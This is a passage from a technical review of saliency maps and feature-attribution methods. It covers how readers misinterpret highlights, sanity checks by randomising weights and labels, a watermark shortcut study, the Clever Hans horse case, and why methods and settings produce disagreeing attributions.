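| With an alternative | Why sports car and not convertible? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are also possible, such as "Why sports car and not other cars?" Most saliency methods answer only the question in the top left corner, and their maps include no warning for readers who have a different question in mind.

Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to the other questions and devised four scores to test them. Each test blacks out the most highlighted pixels, in steps of 10% up to 90%, and tracks the probabilities that the question is about. For "sports car and not convertible", a map does well if removing the highlighted pixels shifts probability from the first class to the second. The researchers tested five methods on each of two kinds of network. The method that came first on all four scores, for both ImageNet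 and COCO (another set of photographs), was an extension of Integrated Gradients that some of the same researchers had invented. It also uses the network's inner layers. On one network it scored 25.1 on the two-class question, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Scores were higher for questions about groups than for questions about single classes, and Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain. That seems premature, because each score has its own formula, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The tests also measure how networks respond to blacked-out images, so they can't show whether people got an answer to their question.

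### What people read into highlights

When an explanation leaves something out, people tend to fill the gap by assuming the system behaved as they would have. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drove too fast and lost control on a bump. A full explanation would include all of this, along with what would have happened with a clean camera. A saliency map of the car's choice of speed might highlight only the sign. An investigator could easily conclude that the car read the sign correctly and ignored it, and then try to fix the wrong part of the system.

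*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes the same problem with highlighted text, where a faithful highlight can still mislead because readers interpret it as if a person had marked it. People mark text for many reasons, such as to summarise it, memorise it or flag something surprising. Readers will assume that the rest of the text didn't matter if they take the highlighted words for a summary, but not if they take them for a few pieces of supporting evidence.

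People also misjudge the weights, even though the map displays them directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each, with the words shaded at random. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Only the shading carried information about importance, but workers also gave lower ratings to short words and higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong positive or negative meanings. Ratings also drifted during the session.

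*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects, including the effect of word length, using longer Wikipedia texts and both SHAP and random scores. Some of the distortion is easy to fix. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared, and adjusting the colours reduced the drift. But neither change helps a reader who misunderstands what the highlighting is for.

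### The case for a shared vocabulary

Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to exchanging only raw signals concerns tasks that unfold over many steps. In these tasks, an agent's plan may depend on rules that no single frame shows. To explain the plan with raw signals, the agent would have to present maps or recordings of many moments, and the person would have to work out the rules from them. They suggest that this difficulty may be why people developed symbolic language. They want people and machines to share a vocabulary for explanations and advice, but machines wouldn't have to reason with it internally, and the two could still exchange images.

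Some members of the group had already built such a system, described in *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020). It lets a user propose an alternative to an agent's plan and ask why the agent didn't follow it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The system tries the alternative in a simulator and finds the step that fails. It then looks for a concept that is missing at that moment but present in every sampled situation where the same step works. Here, it explains that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left. If the alternative works but is worse, the system gives a cost, such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500".

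To compare this with saliency maps, Sreedharan and colleagues used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which players must turn on a switch before they can push a box. Players who made an illegal move saw either the missing condition or a saliency map, then started again. The 23 people shown the missing condition took 44 seconds and 36 steps on average to finish, while the 25 shown maps took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Every map included the switch, so seeing the right location wasn't enough to make the rule obvious. The comparison was somewhat uneven because one group was told the rule and the other had to infer it, but Kambhampati and colleagues' argument is about this difference. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the maps helped at all.

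A shared vocabulary also creates problems, because a program has to detect each concept in the raw input and will sometimes be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues' detectors were more than 99% accurate in these simple games, but the system still had to treat their output as uncertain. In one case it assigned the correct condition a probability of only about 0.51, because the concept was so common that detecting it was weak evidence.

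The vocabulary will also usually be incomplete. If the system rules out every concept it has, it can report that one is missing. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that saliency maps are useful here, because highlighting the relevant part of the scene can help a person name the missing concept. Gaps are harder to notice when the system is interpreting a person's advice, since it may settle on a wrong reading that fits the words it knows. Very capable systems may also rely on concepts that people don't have yet, which the systems would have to teach them. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a review, adds that approximating an agent's behaviour with high-level concepts may be impossible in more complex environments.

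### Combining maps with concepts

A concept without a location can mislead people too. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues imagine a network that labels a cat "carnivore", with the explanation that it detected whiskers. The reader looks at the cat's whiskers, but the network may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Several methods therefore provide both a concept and a map.

Achtibat and colleagues' method, Concept Relevance Propagation, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which merges all the patterns a network has recognised into one map. The extension sends relevance back through one channel at a time to produce a separate map for each pattern, and adds example images in which that channel mattered most. For the northern flicker, the ordinary map highlighted the head, but the most relevant single pattern was the dotted texture of the body. People still have to name the patterns,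 and labels such as "red spot" are the researchers' interpretations of the examples.

In a user study with 25 participants per method, people had to decide from an explanation whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the network. With concept maps, they were right 89% of the time when the border had influenced it and 73% of the time when it hadn't. The figures for Grad-CAM were 75% and 53%. For Integrated Gradients they were 54% and 50%, barely better than guessing, yet this group was the most confident in its answers. Participants also rated the concept maps as the least clear, so asking people which explanation they find clearest could lead a designer to choose the wrong one.

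In *FaCT* (2025), a study with 38 volunteers, maps helped people understand concepts. Participants saw sets of images that activated a concept and rated how well they could interpret it. Adding maps of the relevant pixels raised the rating for simple patterns, such as upward curves, by as much as 2.5 to 3 points on a five-point scale. But people have to find the maps convincing, and in *LLEXICORP* (2025), which pairs written descriptions of concepts with highlighted areas, participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time. When they accepted both the pattern and its location, they found 89% of the explanations useful.

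*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming. Its software lists likely attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a separate segmentation model to find them in photographs. It then works out how the classifier represents each attribute by comparing the classifier's internal activations for image segments that contain the attribute with those for segments that don't. To measure how much an attribute matters, the software blanks out its region and records how far the class probability falls. This takes much less work than collecting examples by hand, but it doesn't fully solve the original problem, because blanking out a yellow beak removes its shape along with its colour. If the probability falls, we can't tell which of the two the classifier used.

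### Interactive maps

Someone could find out by repainting the beak. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues recommend interactive explanations because they let people test their assumptions and correct them when the model does something unexpected.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of interacting with explanations in a bird identification study with 24 people. A slider hid the less important parts of an explanation. An overlay named the part of the bird under the cursor. Menus let people edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study tested how people used the formats, not whether real maps would have been accurate.

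People preferred the overlays to both static explanations and editing, and found them the easiest way to connect pixels with meaning. But an overlay only names the highlighted region, such as a wing, without showing whether its colour or shape mattered. Editing can show this, and 20 of the 24 participants found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level. Twelve also found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by making one change at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend building that restriction into the software.

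None of the formats significantly changed how well people thought they understood the model. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interaction could reinforce mistaken beliefs, since a user might keep editing the image until the explanation matches what they expected.

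## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

Training changes a network's weights, so a map that looks the same whatever the weights are can't show what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One scrambles the weights and the other scrambles the training labels.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

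The first test starts with a trained network and a map of one of its outputs. The researcher replaces the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, then does the same to each layer below in turn until nothing the network learned is left. After each step, the researcher computes the map again and measures how similar it is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and also tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

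For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels. They give the example of a CT scan. If its map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

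One of the methods they tested, Guided Backprop, uses a modified gradient. Many networks contain *ReLUs*, units that pass on positive signals and output 0 for negative ones. Guided Backprop discards negative values whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which makes the maps look cleaner.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
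| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The outline stays, the signs change | The outline stays, the signs change |
| Guided Backprop | The map hardly changes | The map changes but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to classify. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised many layers. But when they kept the plus and minus signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that someone looking only at the map's shape would miss.

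### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector is a program that marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. It uses no model and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. In a picture of a bird against a plain sky, most of the edges belong to the bird, so the edge detector traces the bird. A person who expects the network to have used the bird will take a saliency map that looks like this as confirmation.

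Edges can get into a map in at least two ways. One is that some methods multiply a gradient by the input, or do something close to it, which copies the picture into the map. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the picture's structure still dominated the product. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their similarity to the original map was only about half what it was with the multiplication.

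The network's design can also produce edges in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a picture, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a plain area, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter is random.

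### Is a changed map a better map?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that an unchanged map doesn't always mean the method ignored the network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so an untrained network may highlight it too. They designed tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a set group of five classes. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

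This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, at least in the examples they display, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on what it has learned. But they worry that almost any method might pass the tests if given a suitable task, in which case the tests can't help much in choosing a method.

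The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of pure noise are dissimilar, so a method that returned noise would score extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their apparent success. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If those lower layers barely respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can recover the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In networks where signals can bypass a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

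Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output dropped. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Several members of the team had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, and the team concedes that blurring creates somewhat implausible images. But the results still conflict with those of the randomisation test, so the team would use randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

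The way researchers randomise the weights may also affect the result, although Adebayo and colleagues found no difference between two kinds of random numbers. With another scheme, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that randomisation made the scores much worse at accounting for changes in the output. They suggest that the randomised network responds less smoothly, which makes its gradients noisier, and they note that this depends on the scheme. A map may therefore change partly because of this noise. They also found that text behaves differently from images. In a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, Integrated Gradients maps changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, even with the multiplication. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and summing the scores across the list lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's structure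 survives.

Whether a method passes can even depend on the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that draw boxes around objects, and rated by eye how much the maps changed. Guided Backprop scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 with Faster R-CNN, an older detector. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, where Guided Backprop would discard negative values, so the method behaves like the ordinary gradient. The study used only 15 detections and a scale the researchers devised themselves, but this result follows from how the method works.

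Despite these objections, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a test of faithfulness. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. That seems right, because a map could change whenever the weights do and still highlight the wrong pixels.

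### The watermark study

Comparing networks that all work but have learned different things is more useful than comparing a trained network with a random one, since engineers rarely have to tell those two apart. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compares such networks using three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had it, so the watermark did not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

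They trained 25 networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the images and five random starting points. They measured performance as the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained on the first version had clearly learned the shortcut, since they scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when watermarks were unrelated to the animal.

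Next, Clark and colleagues added the watermark to every test image and made maps of the images with and without it. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backprop). For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a value of 2 means twice the image's average. The importance figures in this table are for watermarked cat photographs.

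| Watermarks in training | Performance on similar images | Performance with unrelated watermarks | Importance, Integrated Gradients | Importance, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Unrelated to the class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Absent | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Without a watermark, the same pixels scored about 1. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark, whether or not the network had learned to use it. An edge detector also highlighted it.

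Clark and colleagues summarise this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in importance that a factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, whether the test image had a watermark explained between 0.45 and 0.67 of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been related to the class in training explained at most 0.03. They conclude that conspicuous structures in the test image influence the maps far more than anything the network has learned.

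The figure of 0.03 leaves out the networks that had never seen a watermark. With them included, training explained between 0.08 and 0.31. So the maps did depend on training, but in a way that would mislead an engineer looking for shortcuts, because the maps gave watermarks the most importance in the networks that had never seen one.

The figure also pools images with and without the watermark. Half of the scores come from images with no watermark to highlight, which makes the effect of training look smaller. On watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the link to the class explained roughly 0.1 to 0.2 of the variation. This is more than 0.03, but still too little for an engineer with a single map and a value of 1.8 to tell which kind of network had produced it.

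### Sensitivity is not information

Some of those highlights may still be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their predictions, and a map that highlighted it could reflect that influence. Clark and colleagues compared the maps with the watermark's link to the class, not with how much the watermark changed each prediction, so their results can't distinguish an unfaithful map from a faithful one that people misread.

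A *suppressor variable* is a feature that carries no information about the answer but that a network can rely on to remove noise from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses the simplest case, in which one measurement contains a signal plus a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance.

Suppose a car has two sensors. The first detects obstacles but also picks up engine vibration, so its reading $x_1$ is the sum of the obstacle and vibration signals. The second sensor's reading, $x_2$, is the vibration signal alone. Obstacles and vibration are each present half the time, independently of each other.

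| Obstacle | Vibration | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second sensor is useless alone, since it reads 1 half the time whether or not there is an obstacle. The first sensor alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, because either an obstacle or vibration could cause a reading of 1. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right.

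In the last row, $f = 2 - 1 = 1$. Gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, all with 0 as the baseline, give the first sensor 2 and the second −1. These scores are faithful, because setting the second reading to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. But an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the highlight that the vibration sensor detects obstacles. If the engineer treated the sensor as a shortcut, removed it and retrained the model, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

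A translucent watermark might work the same way. When it lies over a dog's ear, a network could use the watermark's other pixels to work out what the ear looks like underneath. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that popular methods can't settle whether a feature is a shortcut, because they also give importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes counting a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the answer.

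That definition suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but not an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the vibration sensor broke, since the car would start to make mistakes. The engineer can answer both questions by combining the map with the training data. In the example, a simple count shows that the vibration reading is unrelated to obstacles. Counting watermarks in each class would also show that they were tied to dogs. Such counts can miss features that are uninformative separately but informative together.

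### Absolute values, brightness and the choice of network

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before they measured importance. Taking absolute values turns the vibration sensor's score of −1 into 1, which hides the fact that the model subtracts that sensor's reading. It also removes the signs, which changed most in the randomisation tests. If a network has learned to associate watermarks with dogs, its map should score them as evidence for "dog", while the map of a network that has learned to cancel them out might give them both positive and negative scores. Signed maps might distinguish the two networks better, but the study doesn't report any.

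Another experiment in the study reversed the coding of brightness, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the other variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermarked area now got less importance than it did without the watermark. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues infer that these methods are highly sensitive to raw pixel values.

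The formulas help explain this. The reversed coding puts a pale watermark close to the baseline of 0, so Integrated Gradients gives it little importance, as it did with the black clothes in the earlier example, and the other two methods do something similar. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

A second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, altered the lightness of whole images rather than adding a watermark with sharp edges. When the networks learned to associate dark images with animals and bright ones with vehicles, their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where lightness was unrelated to the class. For four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness still depended mostly on how bright the test image was. The fifth, deconvolution, gave altered lightness slightly more importance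 only in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

All of these results come from small networks with three convolutional layers, using the methods' default settings. The work on object detectors suggests other networks could behave differently. Clark and colleagues reply that, without a theory of when the maps work, good results on one network would give users little guidance on another. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to trust maps in general, but it doesn't show how often the maps go wrong on larger networks.

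### The horse and the watermark

Clark and colleagues chose watermarks because of a well-known discovery in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics from small patches of an image. They were about equally good at recognising horses.

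Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that the deep network and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses differently. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a corner of the picture that contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers erased the tag from one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Erasing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

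These edits establish the shortcut without the map. Clark and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion that the map highlighted the tag *because* the classifier relied on it. In their experiments, maps highlighted watermarks just as readily when the network had not learned to rely on them. The 2019 map might have highlighted the tag because it was conspicuous, and the classifier happened to rely on it too.

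The original comparison offers some evidence that conspicuousness isn't the whole explanation. If it were, both maps should have highlighted the tag, but the deep network's map did not single it out. However, the researchers had to use different propagation rules for the two models, which may have contributed to the difference. Clark and colleagues also did not repeat the original case, since they tested convolutional networks and the model that used the tag was of another kind.

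Lapuschkin and colleagues say the maps were instrumental in the discovery. They point out that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and think the tags would probably have stayed unnoticed without such methods. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of them have worked, still uses a horse classifier with a watermark to illustrate what explainable AI can uncover. Their account of how they came to look in that corner is convincing, though it doesn't show how many conspicuous but harmless objects a similar search would flag.

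A less famous finding from the same work is harder to explain by conspicuousness. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the maps of many images into groups with similar patterns, and one group showed that the deep network was using the borders of aeroplane photographs. Software had added these borders to make the images square. Around aeroplanes they were mostly plain blue, with no edges for an edge detector to highlight. The researchers had missed this when inspecting individual maps by eye. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed substantially.

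## Why do attributions change or disagree?

Attribution scores for a decision can change because someone used a different method, chose different settings for the same method, trained a different model, or altered the input slightly. The cause matters because a new model may well warrant different scores, while a new setting changes the scores even though the model is the same.

### Different methods

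In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same refused loan that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against the refusal.

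Nearly all of them (24) said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they checked whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these checks into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also hold the same rank. If the top three words are "goal, match, striker" in one explanation and "match, goal, striker" in another, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

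One study compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many copies of the input with random noise added. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the result depended on the size of the features. The study measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, and 0.90 for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored larger patches.

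High agreement can also be partly due to chance. One of the datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with only seven features, so two lists of five features picked at random would have a feature agreement of about 0.71 on average.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is a poor way to find surprises. With the car that had learned to rely on its own dashboard light, an engineer who chose this way would pick the map that highlighted the pedestrian over one that highlighted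 the light.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this isn't really disagreement. The methods often compute different quantities, as they did for the emergency brake, so it would be strange if their scores matched. In their view, a difference between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, the same path, the same treatment of absent features and the same way of altering the input. They propose a protocol for anyone who finds a difference:

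1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the raw score and not the probability, and score the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps, to find out how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the difference remains once all of this matches.

Krishna and colleagues' results fit this reply quite well. On COMPAS, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. The methods in each pair compute closely related quantities. The gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed. Approximation error probably explains little of the disagreement between methods, since the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores settled, and for Kernel SHAP on COMPAS they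 ran all 128 combinations of features.

The protocol can show that two scores for a bankruptcy measure different things, but it doesn't solve the data scientists' problem, because someone still has to decide which score is relevant to the refused applicant's question.

### Different settings

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show how much settings matter even for occlusion, which looks like the simplest method. Using a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, they varied the size and shape of the patch they covered and what they covered it with.

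The largest patch, 128 by 128 pixels, covers a sixteenth of an image. Hiding that much changes the prediction more than hiding an 8 by 8 pixel patch, so the scores are higher. But a large patch can hide a narrow river along with both of its banks, and a single score can't show which of them mattered. Patches that follow the outlines in the image reduce this problem.

The choice of filling caused even stranger differences. Water looks dark on radar, so when the researchers filled each patch with the darkest value, they in effect painted water onto dry land, and the maps gave high scores to the land. When they used the average value of land, the maps showed water as supporting the prediction in some groups of scenes and counting against it in others. When they shuffled the pixels within each patch, the maps highlighted the shoreline. An analyst with only one of these maps could conclude that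 the network relied mostly on land, water or the shoreline, depending on the map.

SHAP scores also depend on how the method treats absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes, which used only three of its ten available features. One version of SHAP, which averages predictions over patients who match the known features, gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features as well. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores.

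With noise, no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, so a single value identifies a patient and determines the prediction. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal credit, including those the model doesn't use. A version that replaced absent features with fixed baseline values correctly gave the unused features 0.

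### Different models

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one car's brake uses only the camera and another's uses only the radar. If the camera and radar agreed at every recorded moment, the two cars would brake identically throughout the recordings. A faithful map would attribute the braking entirely to the camera in the first car and to the radar in the second, and this difference would matter as soon as a sensor failed.

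*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction get different explanations. It made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that had assigned the same class. In 35.4% of them, the two models' rankings of features by SHAP score had a correlation below 0.5. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for a model built from decision trees (38% of the importance) and age for a linear model (42%).

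Models of the same type agreed with each other much more than tree-based models agreed with linear ones. This is partly because a linear model gives age the same weight for everyone, so a person's SHAP score for age depends only on how far their age is from the average. A decision tree can give age a lot of weight for people with several convictions and hardly any for everyone else.

"The same prediction" here means the same label. Two models may both label a defendant high-risk when one gives a risk of 51% and the other 99%, but the scores to be explained are different. Two models that computed the same function on every input would get the same SHAP scores, given the same reference data. So the study isn't evidence that SHAP is unfaithful, but it does mean that a defendant who is told "it was mostly your age" has learned something about the model the court happened to buy, and perhaps not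 much about the evidence in the case.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays and compared maps from early and late in training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

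With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, at 0.777, ahead of DenseNet201 at 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 came first at 0.690 and InceptionV3 fell to 0.643. A company could make either InceptionV3 or DenseNet201 look more stable by choosing the method. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods. The networks also became better at diagnosis between the two stages, so some of the changes in the maps may reflect what they learned.

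### Small changes in the input

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) summarises earlier findings that nearly identical inputs can get very different maps, even when people can't see the change and the predicted label stays the same. The emergency brake shows how this can happen. When both signals are 0.49, the braking force is 0.98 and each detector's gradient is 1. When both are 0.51, the braking force is only 0.02 higher, at 1, but each gradient is 0, so the gradient map is blank. Each detector's Integrated Gradients attribution rises only from 0.49 to 0.5.

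The jump in the gradient is faithful, because the brake stops responding once the signals add up to 1. A gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong, so an unstable map may be correct when the model's response changes abruptly.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on maps supplied by the company under audit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) uses a stricter test, which considers only input changes that leave the model's output unchanged. For example, if moving a dog to the left side of a picture doesn't change the output, the highlights should move left with the dog.

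### The constant shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a case in which a model's inputs change but its behaviour doesn't. The construction works even for a model with a single feature, such as $f(x) = 2x$, which outputs 2 at $x = 1$. Adding 3 to every input would raise the output by 6, so the new model subtracts 6 to compensate, giving $g(x) = 2x - 6$. The old input of 1 becomes 4, and the output is still 2.

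| | $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 1$ | $g(x) = 2x - 6$ at $x = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline stays at 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moves from 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues did the same with networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network received black as 0 and white as 1, and the other received black as −1 and white as 0. Both were right 98.3% of the time. Their gradient maps were identical, but their maps from gradient times input differed. Their Integrated Gradients maps also differed when the baseline was 0, which is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. When the baseline was a black image for both networks (0 for the first and −1 for the second), the Integrated Gradients maps were identical.

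Kindermans and colleagues count this as a failure of reliability. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) considers the comparison unfair because it shifts the input but not the zero baseline. When Tan shifted both by the same amount, the map didn't change. Sundararajan and Najmi use temperature to illustrate the general rule. A feature's score shouldn't depend on whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit, provided that the input, baseline and model are all converted.

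The score of 8 is arithmetically correct, since $g(4) - g(0) = 2 - (-6) = 8$. Whether the comparison is useful depends on what 0 means. If $x$ is a temperature and the engineers have only moved the zero point, 1 on one scale and 4 on the other are the same temperature, and the shift should not change the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes this requirement as especially compelling for variables that have no natural zero.

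If $x$ is a number of missed loan payments, though, 0 means no missed payments, and the difference between missing one payment and missing four is real, not a change of labels. The functions $f$ and $g$ are then two different lending rules, and 8 correctly measures the effect of four missed payments under the second.

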